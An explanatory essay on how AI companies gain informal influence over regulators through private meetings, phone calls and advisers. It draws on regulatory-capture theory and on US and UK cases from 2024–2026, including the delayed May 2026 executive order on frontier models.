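# Informal Access and Relationship-Building as Channels of AI Industry Influence over Regulators

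## What informal influence is and how researchers recognise capture

AI companies have a large stake in government decisions about AI and try to influence them in many ways. Some of these, such as hiring a registered lobbyist or responding in writing to a public consultation, leave a public record, while others leave little or none. For example, at a private dinner hosted by an investor, the chief executive of an AI company might sit next to an official who is drafting AI rules and explain why a certain testing requirement would be hard to meet. The executive is not a lobbyist, nobody has offered anyone money, and no lobbying register would show the conversation.

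Informal access is contact with officials, outside registered lobbying and public consultation, through which a company can shape what they know or decide. It includes dinners, phone calls to political leaders (such as those to the US president in May 2026), closed-door briefings, seats on advisory committees, lending staff to government and hiring people who have just left it. Most of this is legal, and much of it is useful, since officials who never talk to AI developers are likely to write poor rules for them.

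Informal access depends mostly on time, attention and acquaintance. Registered lobbying, campaign donations and research funding also carry influence, but they are separate subjects with their own rules and literature. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. Its list of industry tactics has separate entries for lobbying, political contributions and research sponsorship, and it defines private meetings as contact outside the channels that lobbying transparency laws regulate. Because this distinction depends on the law, some informal contact becomes registered contact when a legislature widens its lobbying law, even if nobody behaves differently.

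### When influence counts as capture

The main worry about informal access is that it can lead to regulatory capture, in which industry influence produces a policy or pattern of enforcement that serves private interests against the public interest. To count as capture, an outcome must be against the public interest and industry influence must have caused it. A bad rule that officials devised on their own is therefore not capture, and neither is a good rule that a company persuaded a regulator to adopt. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) bases its study of AI policy on these two conditions.

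The modern literature starts with *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the economist George Stigler argued that an industry, as a rule, acquires the regulation it lives under, and that the regulation works "primarily for its benefit". The state can force people to do things, which no company can, and an industry with enough political weight can use that power to obtain cash, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes or fix prices. The US aviation regulator, for example, had by then not let a single new trunk airline start up since 1938, and butter producers wanted the state to hold back margarine.

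Stigler's evidence came from outcomes. By the early 1930s every US state limited the size and weight of trucks, which had begun to take freight from the railways. Stigler expected looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where the average rail haul was long (trucks threatened the railways mainly on short hauls), and where the roads were good enough to bear heavy loads. So he fitted an equation of the form

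weight limit = a + b × (farm trucks) + c × (length of rail haul) + d × (share of good roads)

and found that b, c and d were all positive, as predicted. Together the three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Two states were less subtle. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of payload if it served one railway station, and 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

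This method does not require observing meetings between railway managers and legislators. That helps when meetings leave no record, but it also means the pattern could have other causes. States with many farm trucks, for example, may have had good public reasons to allow heavy ones. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, and a fiftieth-anniversary critique in ProMarket, an online magazine about economics and regulation, lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

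Later scholars set a higher bar. In the *Introduction* to their 2013 edited book, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the business scholar David Moss say capture requires that regulation turn away from the public interest "consistently or repeatedly" and "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A single favour after a dinner would not meet this definition. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book in New Rambler Review, highlights their complaint that most people who allege capture make no rigorous attempt to establish cause. In *Regulatory Capture*, the lawyer Scott Hempling (2014) narrows the term differently, classing bribes, threats to block a regulator's reappointment and promises of a later job as corruption instead. Most other writers count a promised job as one of the standard means of capture, so people who agree on the facts of a case can still disagree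 about whether it is capture.

Even with hindsight, it is hard to tell whether the public-interest condition is met. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), by the legal scholar James Kwak, begins with a California woman, Barbara Smiley, who sued Citibank in 1992 over credit card late fees. During the case, the main federal regulator of national banks proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. Under federal law, this left Citibank bound only by the law of South Dakota, where it had put its card business. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Citibank won.

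This looks like capture, but one can argue that freeing banks from fifty sets of state fee rules makes credit cheaper, and Kwak allows that the regulator may simply have read the statute that way. He doubts that the financial crisis that began in 2007 was a fluke, but he grants that a sensible policy can have bad results. He finds other conduct much harder to excuse, such as a federal agency letting the lender IndyMac backdate an injection of capital so that it looked healthier than it was.

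Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests testing for capture by comparing a policy with the aims that lawmakers wrote into statute. This helps with laws such as the EU's AI Act, which names health, safety and fundamental rights among the things it protects, but is much less useful where lawmakers have not yet said what they want. Carpenter also treats capture as a matter of degree. At the two ends of the scale, Kwak describes strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, and weak capture, which only reduces the good that the regulation does.

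Contact alone proves neither condition. If a minister meets an AI company on Monday and drops a proposed rule on Friday, the company may have persuaded the minister. The minister may also have already decided and taken the meeting as a courtesy, or the company may have been right that the rule would do harm. To show capture, a researcher needs some evidence of what the minister would have done without the meeting, and an argument that the rule was worth having. Selection makes this harder, because companies seek out officials who already agree with them, and those officials are more likely to accept the invitation. Friendly policy would therefore go along with frequent meetings even if the meetings changed nothing.

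Influence still requires some contact between the company and the official, either direct or through an intermediary such as a trade association, a think tank or a newspaper. Researchers can therefore use good records of contact to decide where to look. If the records were complete, they would also clear some officials of suspicion.

### How contact can turn into influence

The oldest explanation of capture is that officials respond to incentives. An agency may depend on the firms it regulates for funding, firms may support legislators who then pressure the agency, or a regulator may hope for a better-paid job in the industry. In a chapter of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), the economist Luigi Zingales explains how the hope of a job can influence regulators without a corrupt bargain. Regulators' expertise is specific to one industry, and many of their best job prospects are in it.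 Taxpayers have little reason to follow a regulator's work, so those who notice whether it is good or bad are mostly the people being regulated. An official who may want an industry job therefore has a reason to be agreeable, even if nobody has mentioned one. Researchers can test this incentive more directly than the others because job moves leave records.

Officials who are honest and indifferent to money can still reach the industry's preferred answer because the industry supplied the facts. Dal Bó (2006) analyses this in *Regulatory Capture*, a review of the theory and evidence, using a three-level model of lawmakers, an agency and a firm. The firm knows things about itself that the lawmakers cannot see, such as its true costs, so they set up the agency to find them out. The firm gains whenever the agency fails to learn something, or learns it and keeps quiet. For AI, the hidden fact might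 be how a model behaved in a company's internal tests.

Information capture is influence that an industry gains because officials depend on it for facts, or see mainly the facts it selects. The law professor Wendy Wagner, whose work Kwak summarises, used the term more narrowly, to describe how a well-funded industry can overwhelm US agencies with complicated material because they must consider every submission they receive.

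*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tests that narrower version for AI. Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. The study found little support for treating public comments alone as a means of information capture.

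This finding is somewhat reassuring about the formal channel, but the study measured what commenters cited and did not establish which comments changed a rule. A company with inside knowledge of its subject may also need fewer citations. The study covers only written comments. If companies do gain an advantage from information, they are more likely to gain it in private briefings, where rivals don't see the slides and nobody files them in a public docket.

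The remaining route is cultural capture, which is influence gained because officials share the industry's outlook, have social ties to it or think highly of its leaders. Kwak developed the idea to explain why US financial regulators sided with the banks so often in the years before the financial crisis. Many of them seem to have sincerely believed that deregulation was good for the country. He argues that people adopt beliefs for reasons other than argument and evidence, and that an industry can make use of this. He quotes the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who thought that regulators absorb the views of the people they associate with and come to think that "what's good for Wall Street is good for America".

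Dinners suit cultural capture very well, but it is also the hardest route to establish. In a 2013 blog post, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, Kwak wrote that the hard part of his paper was telling cultural capture apart from plain ideology. An official who admires technology founders and distrusts regulation may have picked up both attitudes at dinners with them, or may have already held them.

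### What AI policy experts told interviewers

The usual starting point for AI is the study by Wei and colleagues, who interviewed 17 experts in January and February 2024. Two were current or former congressional staff, five were academics or researchers, six worked in US civil society, and four were at European or British organisations. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI models. In interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, the interviewer showed each expert a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked whether any were missing and which mattered most in AI. Coders then counted the interviews in which each way of influencing policy came up as important.

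| Mechanism | Interviews, out of 17 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and remedies officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, salon dinners, panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Influence over university research and researchers |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about AI systems, or releasing flattering ones |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Deference to technical experts and admired executives |
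| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored content, joint events, ties with journalists |

Most of the interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time, though many were uneasy about how much influence the industry had. Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that capture had already happened. There was also little policy to capture, since the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were not yet enforcing any regulation of general-purpose AI.

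For informal access, the "advocacy" row is the most interesting but the least helpful. It combines registered lobbying, which has public totals, with salon dinners and private meetings, which do not, so its figure of 13 does not show how important dinners are. The paper cites three interviewees for the dinners and other social events and three others for the private meetings, but only as examples, not as counts. Much of the supporting evidence in that part of the paper concerns formal contact. For example, industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI issues in 2023, and 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission members held that year were with industry.

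The counts also do not measure how much each kind of influence affected policy. Agenda-setting was mentioned fifteen times and status seven. This shows that people close to the process think about agenda-setting a lot, and perhaps that it is easy to recognise on a printed list, but it does not show that agenda-setting changed more policy. The researchers acknowledge that the sample was not random, and the experts had their own reasons to notice some kinds of influence more than others.

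The interviews better convey how influence feels from the inside. One interviewee said that officials more or less have to meet lobbyists, because a refusal looks like a snub. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight in the "technical weeds", where officials face people who know far more and who produce the statistics. Another interviewee, from a European think tank, thought that politicians echo executives partly because they want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". The former staffer also said that witnesses from a cryptocurrency exchange at a congressional hearing mixed useful expertise with points that suited the company. That seems a fair picture of the problem, because an official who refused to hear such people would also lose their expertise.

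Unlike Stigler, most of the experts also feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and one thought regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Dickinson (2026) is closer to Stigler. In *Law Proofing the Future*, he argues that new laws written for AI will tend to entrench the largest companies, because those companies have the most to gain from shaping them, and that general law is safer.

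Supporters and opponents of AI regulation accuse each other of serving the industry, and Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some of the companies' accusations. The disagreement extends to what the public interest is. The experts named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but experts also named innovation, competitiveness and legal certainty, and a policy that undermines one of these goals may serve another.

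### What a sample of news can show

Birhane and colleagues instead looked for evidence of influence in news coverage. Experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss news reports. They also read the literature on the tobacco, oil and pharmaceutical industries, and drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories. The researchers then applied the list to 100 news articles and found 249 instances of these mechanisms.

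Of the 100 articles, 75 were Reuters stories from the periods around four events: the first global AI summit, held in the United Kingdom in 2023, the final negotiations on the EU AI Act, and the later summits in South Korea and France. The researchers drew the other 25 at random from a pool of stories they had gathered for being about capture. The team's summary of the paper describes all 100 as published around the four events, but the paper's account of its method does not support this.

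How common these tactics appear to be depends heavily on how the articles were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 hand-gathered articles but only 3% of the 75 from Reuters. The revolving door, in which people move between government posts and jobs in the industry that government oversees, appeared in 24% of the first group and 5% of the second.

The stories were also difficult to classify. Two people labelled each of the 100 articles separately, and they initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21. For 35 articles, they had no mechanism in common. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any label they could not agree on. This procedure is reasonable, but the initial disagreement suggests that people who know the subject well can interpret the same story differently.

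The 249 instances also may not all meet the two conditions for capture above. They include hyping a technology, breaking existing law and complaining in public about unfair rules, all of which a company can do without changing any policy. Birhane and colleagues call their study descriptive and say that it cannot show whether the mechanisms affected regulation, though they also urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. The count alone cannot support that conclusion, which has to rest on the wider literature they review.

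News reports are also a limited source on informal access because they include only the private meetings that somebody disclosed or leaked. Of the 15 articles that contained the complaint about "red tape", six also involved lobbying and six involved private meetings, so reporters do sometimes find out about these meetings. How often they miss one is unknown, and a low count could mean either that few meetings happened or that companies and officials kept them quiet. News coverage is useful for establishing that a practice exists and for finding cases to investigate, but it is a poor guide to how common the practice is.

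### The officials who oversee frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few public bodies do most of the work of overseeing it in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union:

- The White House sets US federal policy on AI, through executive orders and through voluntary commitments that it obtains from companies.
- CAISSI, a body within the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models; it began as the AI Safety Institute and then went by the name CAISI.
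- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), known as the AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests frontier models for the British government, under the sponsorship of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act.

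## Private meetings and phone calls with political leaders

An AI company that dislikes what one of these bodies is planning can appeal to the politician who oversees it. A president can cancel an order that agencies have spent weeks negotiating, and a British technology secretary can change a policy before anyone outside the department has seen it. Most of this contact is lawful, and much of it is routine. However, outsiders usually learn only that it happened, and sometimes they don't learn of it at all.

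### How a company gets access and what it does with it

Companies can request meetings with political leaders directly or get help from an adviser. Freedom-of-information documents in Tech.eu's *Anthropic met UK tech secretary every month in Q1* show that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked to see Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, and Keir Starmer, then the prime minister. Anthropic's chief executive or its policy chief met Kyle in each of the first three months of 2025. The Guardian reported in May 2026, based on redacted minutes, that Starmer's business adviser, Varun Chandra, had agreed to help the head of Oracle's UK business meet the prime minister.

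Companies that get to know politicians in opposition can more easily continue the conversation when those politicians take office. In September 2024, two months after Labour won the general election, Kyle and the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, held a call with executives of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Kyle reminded them of his contact with Amazon while in opposition, including a visit to its Seattle headquarters, according to *Revealed*, an investigation by the British newsletter Democracy for Sale.

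The effect of meeting political leaders depends on timing. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, met Kyle 19 days after the election, when the new government was still working out its AI policy. At the 25-minute meeting, with about six civil servants present, Hassabis agreed to act as an industry "sense check" on the government's work on AI opportunities, legislation and safety. Someone in that role can affect which ideas get written down at all, and this influence leaves no deleted text to find later. Contact just before a decision can achieve less because the options are mostly fixed, but it can still stop or cut back a policy, and opponents have little time to respond.

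Much of what people discuss in these meetings is routine, such as investment plans, energy prices and the next summit. But on the Amazon call, Matt Garman, the head of Amazon Web Services, asked for the ministers' views on the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator. The CMA was then investigating both his company's position in cloud computing and Amazon's investment in Anthropic. Kyle noted that the regulator was independent, called himself the "sector's champion" and said that he "would advocate" for Amazon. Later that month the CMA announced that it would not pursue the Anthropic investigation, though it continued the one into cloud computing. Kyle's offer is on record, but the timing of the decision does not establish that he acted on the offer or that doing so changed the outcome.

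The public record of such meetings is thin. *Ministerial meetings, July to September 2024* (2025), a return from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes Kyle's first contacts with Apple, Amazon and Meta, all on 9 July 2024, as introductory meetings on the government's priorities for tech and online safety. An internal DSIT briefing on Amazon lists topics that officials thought might come up, including the CMA's investigations and legislation on frontier AI safety, neither of which is mentioned in the return's stated purpose. Anyone who wanted more detail had to ask for it, and DSIT's *Tech Industry meetings* shows that the department released some of the briefings and readouts from the summer of 2024 in June 2025.

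Other people affected by the policy are usually absent from these meetings. Kyle met Bereaved Families for Online Safety two days after he saw the technology companies, but because the meetings were separate, neither side could answer the other. Civil servants attend scheduled meetings, take notes, and can tell the minister afterwards if a claim was wrong. They are often not included when someone phones or texts the politician.

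### The phone calls of 21 May 2026

The best-known late phone call in AI policy concerns a US executive order on frontier models. In spring 2026, Anthropic declined to publicly release a model called Mythos, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software security flaws. White House officials spent weeks drafting a response, with extensive input from technology companies.

The draft, which Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed in full, mostly directed the government to improve its own cyber defences. The disputed part was a voluntary review. A developer could ask the government whether a model under development was a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose cyber capabilities exceeded a threshold set through classified tests. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide. If the model qualified, the developer could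 give the government access for up to 90 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government would help to choose. A separate clause ruled out reading any of this as authority for a mandatory licence.

According to *Silicon override* (2026), a reprint of the Washington Post's account, officials briefed David Sacks on the order early in the week of the signing, and he said he could live with it but wanted a shorter window. Sacks, a venture capitalist, had stepped down as the White House's "AI and crypto czar" in late March but still advised the president. On Tuesday 19 May the White House shared a readout of the order with industry officials. Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026) report in Politico that companies pushed to cut the 90-day window to 14 days (*Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*).

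On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a ceremony the next afternoon. Officials were still arguing late that night over how burdensome the order would be. Sacks, whom the White House had counted as a supporter, began raising concerns that the voluntary scheme might become mandatory.

On Thursday morning, Sacks phoned the president. A senior White House official told Politico that Sacks made the call "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included, and derailed it". Trump then told reporters that he had postponed the signing because he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of the US lead over China. *AI Governance by Phone Call*, by the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), reports that the cancellation came roughly three hours before the ceremony, when some of the executives were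 already in the air.

The role of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who both run companies that develop advanced AI models, is less clear. The Washington Post reported that last-minute calls with them and with Sacks helped persuade Trump not to sign. But one of the Post's sources said the Musk and Zuckerberg calls took place on Thursday afternoon, after the president had decided to postpone. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reported that all three conversations took place between Wednesday night and Thursday morning.

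Musk wrote on X that the Post's claim was false, that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign, and that he still did not know what was in the order. Meta likewise said that Zuckerberg spoke to the president only afterwards, Pigman (2026) reported for the news agency AFP in *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. The Post's chronology fits these denials better than the Post's opening claim, because Trump had announced the postponement that morning. Axios's chronology contradicts the denials. Phone logs would settle the matter. Without them, it is fair to say only that both men spoke to the president at about that time, not that either of them stopped the order.

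The evidence about Sacks is better. Politico had three sources for his intervention, the Post's account agrees, and neither article includes a denial from him. He had also made the same case on his podcast that month, saying that pre-release approval solved "a problem that didn't really exist", since companies were already holding back models like Mythos. Still, the sources are anonymous, and at least some of them were officials whose work he had just upset. Those officials may have found it easier to blame an outsider's phone call than to admit they had misread the president.

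The industry was divided over the order. OpenAI supported its outline, and Chris Lehane, the company's top lobbyist, had told reporters the week before that OpenAI believed in working with the government on safety. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Anthropic also favoured the voluntary system. Both companies already gave models to CAISSI (then called CAISI) for testing before release, so a voluntary scheme required less of them than it might have required of a newcomer. Lobbying privately for an order is as much a use of informal access as lobbying against it.

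The call also shows that arguments made in a private conversation can go unanswered, even when nobody lies. Sacks argued that reviews would slow small updates to models and that a later administration could abuse the system. White House officials had answers to both points, saying that minor updates would not be delayed and that the order would not bind a future president anyway. If Politico's source is right that nobody else knew about the call, nobody was there to give these answers.

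People outside the industry had to use more public means. That week Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and more than 60 other conservatives signed an open letter urging the president to test and approve powerful models before release. Trump may have seen the letter, but its signatories did not speak to him by phone on Thursday morning. Kahn also cites a poll by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, which found that 79% of Republican voters favoured government safety testing before release. The institute published it on Friday, the day after the president called off the signing.

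### What the president signed on 2 June

On Tuesday 2 June, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony, Trump signed an order with the same title without holding a ceremony (Fortune, 2026). The Federal Register, the US government's official journal, published the signed text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), so anyone can compare it with the leaked draft.

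| Provision | Draft of May | Order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before a covered model goes to other trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Commerce Department's part in designing the scheme | Agencies consult the director of its standards institute, NIST | Agencies consult the Secretary of Commerce, through that director |
| Participation by developers | Voluntary | Voluntary |
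| Who decides which models count | Director of the NSA | Director of the NSA |
| Mandatory licensing | Clause ruling it out | Same clause |

In both texts, the window is a period before release to other trusted partners, which may come well before public release. Several news reports instead described it as a period before public release. The window is also a maximum. Under the draft, a developer could have offered the government 30 days or none, so the change reduced the time the government could ask for but not necessarily the time it would have received.

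Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, called the signed text "nearly identical" to the leaked one. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note from the Washington lobbying firm BGR, managing director Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, said that Sacks might have won the battle over delay but "lost the war". Cooksey's firm sells access, so he knows the business, but he also has clients in mind.

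Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) gives Sacks more credit. Its source said that he secured the 30-day window, a voluntary framework where others wanted a mandatory one, and a limit to advanced models. The article also reports that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, an economic official, pushed for the clause against mandatory licensing. Only the shorter window is new, because the leaked draft already contained the voluntary framework, the limit to covered frontier models and the licensing clause, word for word. Sacks may have won those other points before the draft leaked, or may have defended them later against officials who wanted to go further, but they cannot have resulted from the Thursday call.

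The order came back because other people also had access. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits its revival to the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, who worked with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had also told the administration that it could not delay an order indefinitely, because their models kept getting more powerful. Officials worked through the weekend and met on Monday 1 June, with Sacks joining by phone. Trump approved the order that night, once he felt that enough of the industry accepted 30 days.

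### Whether the calls mattered

The main rival explanation is that Trump needed no persuading. A source told Axios that the order was delayed mainly because he "just hates regulation". His record gives this some support. On his first day back in office he scrapped his predecessor's order on AI, which required companies to share safety test results with the government. Axios later reported that he was "not keen" on the first version of the new order. Given those views, he might have balked at the text as soon as he read it closely.

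Trump's standing dislike of regulation probably made him receptive to Sacks's call, and the call probably led him to act on that dislike when he did. The dislike alone does not fully explain the timing, because he already held it on Wednesday, when his staff sent the invitations. It also does not explain why he signed nearly the same text twelve days later instead of dropping the order.

The delay may also have had other causes. Four people told Politico that it was due in part to chief executives who could not attend at short notice, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all expected to send more junior people. Some of the sources in Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said the same. The administration was also divided. TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026) describes three camps among senior staff,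 one of which wanted lighter rules to help companies compete with China. Sacks's call to the president may therefore have tipped a close decision more than it reversed a settled one.

The evidence of industry influence is stronger for the length of the window. Companies asked for 14 days, the draft allowed 90, and the signed order allowed 30. Sacks had wanted a shorter window before he phoned the president. According to WIRED, Trump signed when he judged that the industry would accept the number. The White House was consulting the companies, so they did not need a secret call to influence the length.

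The change would amount to regulatory capture only if the result were also against the public interest. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft, granted that 90 days was a real burden for a company in a fast race. They also doubted that CAISI had the staff to review every model that might queue up in that time, noting that developers had released six models in one recent three-month span. Thirty days might be a reasonable compromise, or it might be too short to find and patch a dangerous flaw. The order contains no reasoning on this point, and the agencies have not published the framework they later built under it.

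The delay moved the agencies' deadline for setting up their classified tests, 60 days after signature, by only 12 days, from 20 July to 1 August. Frazier and Rozenshtein objected more to the process. They thought that settled, contestable rules made calmly would be better than rules made in a panic after an attack, and that US AI policy currently depended on "whomever the president happened to talk to last". The president reached the revised order in much the same way, by phone with a different set of people, so it did not answer their complaint.

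### Counting meetings in the United Kingdom

Britain has better data on such contacts, though no single episode as dramatic as this one. The largest count comes from *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026), an analysis of official data by the anti-corruption charity Transparency International UK. It found 42 AI-related engagements in 2022 and almost 500 in 2025. These figures include Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament as well as UK government ministers.

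Other counts use different people, companies and periods, and none can be added to another.

| Count | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 42, rising to almost 500 | 2022 and 2025 | AI-related engagements with UK ministers, Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament (Transparency International UK) |
| 161 | July to December 2024 | Meetings of UK ministers and some senior officials with five large technology companies and two trade groups (Democracy for Sale) |
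| 16 | October 2024 to October 2025 | Meetings of one adviser, Varun Chandra, with six US technology companies (The Guardian) |

Of the 161 meetings, 90 were between ministers and Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta or Microsoft; 47 were between those companies and senior officials at DSIT and the Cabinet Office; and 24 were between ministers and the trade groups techUK and the Startup Coalition. Google alone had 46. The count includes meetings on any subject.

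Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister “too cosy” with Google and Amazon* (2025) counted 15 meetings between Kyle himself and seven US companies in the first quarter of 2025, up from 10 in the quarter before. Google and Anthropic had four each, Amazon and OpenAI two each, and Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia one each. He also travelled to San Francisco, where he met OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia.

After ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, many organisations had a reason to talk to ministers about AI, and civil servants may now log as AI some meetings they would once have logged as "digital policy". The eleven-fold rise therefore does not mean that AI companies met politicians eleven times as often, or that they became eleven times as influential. The positions taken in the meetings are more telling than the growth in their number. Of 103 AI-related meetings with Scottish politicians since 2022, 63%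 were used to argue for more use of AI or for building things such as data centres, 9% covered AI's risks, and the rest were neutral.

Transparency International UK also cites a report by Spotlight on Corruption, another campaign group, on who lobbied the UK government about data centres between July 2024 and June 2026. Businesses made up 79% of the organisations. Two were community groups, and none were environmental groups. Perhaps few community or environmental groups asked for a meeting. But a minister who hears almost entirely from people who want to build data centres will probably know more about planning delays than about water use.

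DSIT's *Ministerial meetings, October to December 2025* (2026) lists meetings that Liz Kendall, by then the technology secretary, held with Microsoft and the computing company CoreWeave, but also with Universal Music Group about AI and copyright and with the media regulator Ofcom about online safety. The CoreWeave entry gives the purpose as "To discuss AI infrastructure", which does not show whether the company asked for anything, such as planning reform or cheap electricity.

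### Advisers and private messages

These returns leave out special advisers, the political appointees who work for ministers and often decide whom the ministers see. Chandra's 16 meetings are therefore missing from the official counts. The Guardian made four freedom-of-information requests over 12 months to get details of them. The meetings involved 13 senior executives of Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Apple and Meta. Regulatory reform came up in at least four of the meetings, and Meta, Microsoft and Oracle raised AI, data centres or the government's AI growth zones, where data centres get easier planning approval.

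OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from the list because the Guardian asked only about six other companies. The Cabinet Office refused a request for all of Chandra's external meetings, calling it "vexatious" and too burdensome to answer. The figure of sixteen is therefore a minimum, and it cannot show that some AI companies had less access to him than others.

Critics have pointed out that early in 2025 Chandra discussed removing "barriers for businesses" with three Apple executives on the same day that Reeves told regulators to cut rules that held back growth. The overhaul of the regulators led to the removal of the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, as the CMA prepared to use new powers against dominant technology companies. Reeves later said that businesses, especially in tech, had kept raising concerns about the CMA, which is fairly good evidence that the companies' complaints reached her.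 The Apple meeting adds little evidence of influence, because the overhaul would have taken more than a day to plan. It was also reportedly Chandra's own idea, so he may have been telling Apple about a policy he already favoured.

Private messages are even harder to find. In February 2026 an executive at Palantir, a US data-analysis company that runs a data platform for the National Health Service, sent a briefing note over WhatsApp to Zubir Ahmed, then a health minister. The note argued for adding family doctors' records to the platform, although ministers had told Parliament in 2023 that those records would stay out. It acknowledged that the politics was "not straightforward" and advised Ahmed to "get ahead of" the issue before opponents exploited it. The messages also included frequent requests for meetings.

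Campbell (2026) published *WhatsApps show Palantir lobbying to include GP data* for Foxglove, a non-profit that obtained the messages and campaigns to end Palantir's contract. He describes the messages as pressure on the minister, though a supporter might see a supplier proposing an extension of its own product, as suppliers routinely do. The channel was unusual because a proposal to reverse a promise to Parliament went to a minister's phone, with advice on handling the opposition, and the public learned of it nine months later. Campbell does not report any action by Ahmed in response. In November 2026 the government was reviewing the whole contract and had to decide by December whether to extend it.

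The evidence that advice became policy is stronger in another Palantir case. Amin and Geoghegan (2026), in *Revealed*, describe a closed-door review that Palantir led of how the Ministry of Defence buys software. Palantir's UK head, Louis Mosley, presented it in person to a defence minister, Luke Pollard, in February 2026. Its recommendations included reducing paperwork and expanding existing contracts without new competition. The ministry rejected only one of the 35 recommendations outright and later reported significant progress on the proposals. Around the same time, the ministry gave Palantir a £240 million contract without competition.

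That can reasonably be called influence, since the ministry asked for proposals and then acted on them. But buying software faster may be good for the armed forces, and many officials probably wanted less paperwork before Palantir suggested it. The case is also about procurement, and no comparable British record of advice and adoption has come out for frontier AI rules.

The government is open about wanting these relationships. DSIT told Tech.eu that it made "no apologies" for regular contact with a sector that employs nearly two million people, and that engagement had helped attract £44 billion of investment in AI alone. Downing Street called meeting businesses "a core and entirely expected part" of Chandra's role. In the House of Lords, the minister Baroness Jones called the claim that government listens only to big tech "as unfair as it is unfounded".

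The government has good reasons to meet AI companies. It has to talk to the companies that build data centres if it wants them built, and DSIT could hardly write rules for frontier models without speaking to Google DeepMind. These reasons do less to justify keeping the minutes from the public or hearing from so few people who worry about the risks. A company that can promise billions in investment can also withhold the money when it dislikes a rule.

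### What a White House visit is worth

Economists have tried to measure the value of access by looking at share prices. *All the President's Friends* (2017), by Jeffrey Brown and Jiekun Huang of the University of Illinois, uses White House visitor logs from 2009 to 2015, when Barack Obama was president. The logs record 2,286 visits by top corporate executives, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2017).

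For each visit, Brown and Huang compared the company's share price with the price expected from market movements. They added up the differences over 51 trading days, from 10 days before the visit to 40 days after. The average gain was about 0.87%, or about $87 million for a company worth $10 billion. Most of the gain came from meetings with the president and his top aides.

The White House may simply invite companies that are already doing well, so Brown and Huang also looked at scheduled visits that did not happen, and found no significant gain. They also used Donald Trump's unexpected victory in November 2016, which suddenly made access to the Obama White House much less valuable. Over the next three days, companies that had enjoyed that access did about 0.8 percentage points worse than the market, Financial Advisor reported.

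Both tests help, but neither is conclusive. A company might cancel a visit because something has gone wrong, which would itself hold down its share price. And companies close to the Obama administration may have been in industries, such as renewable energy, that investors expected to suffer under Trump regardless of any visits.

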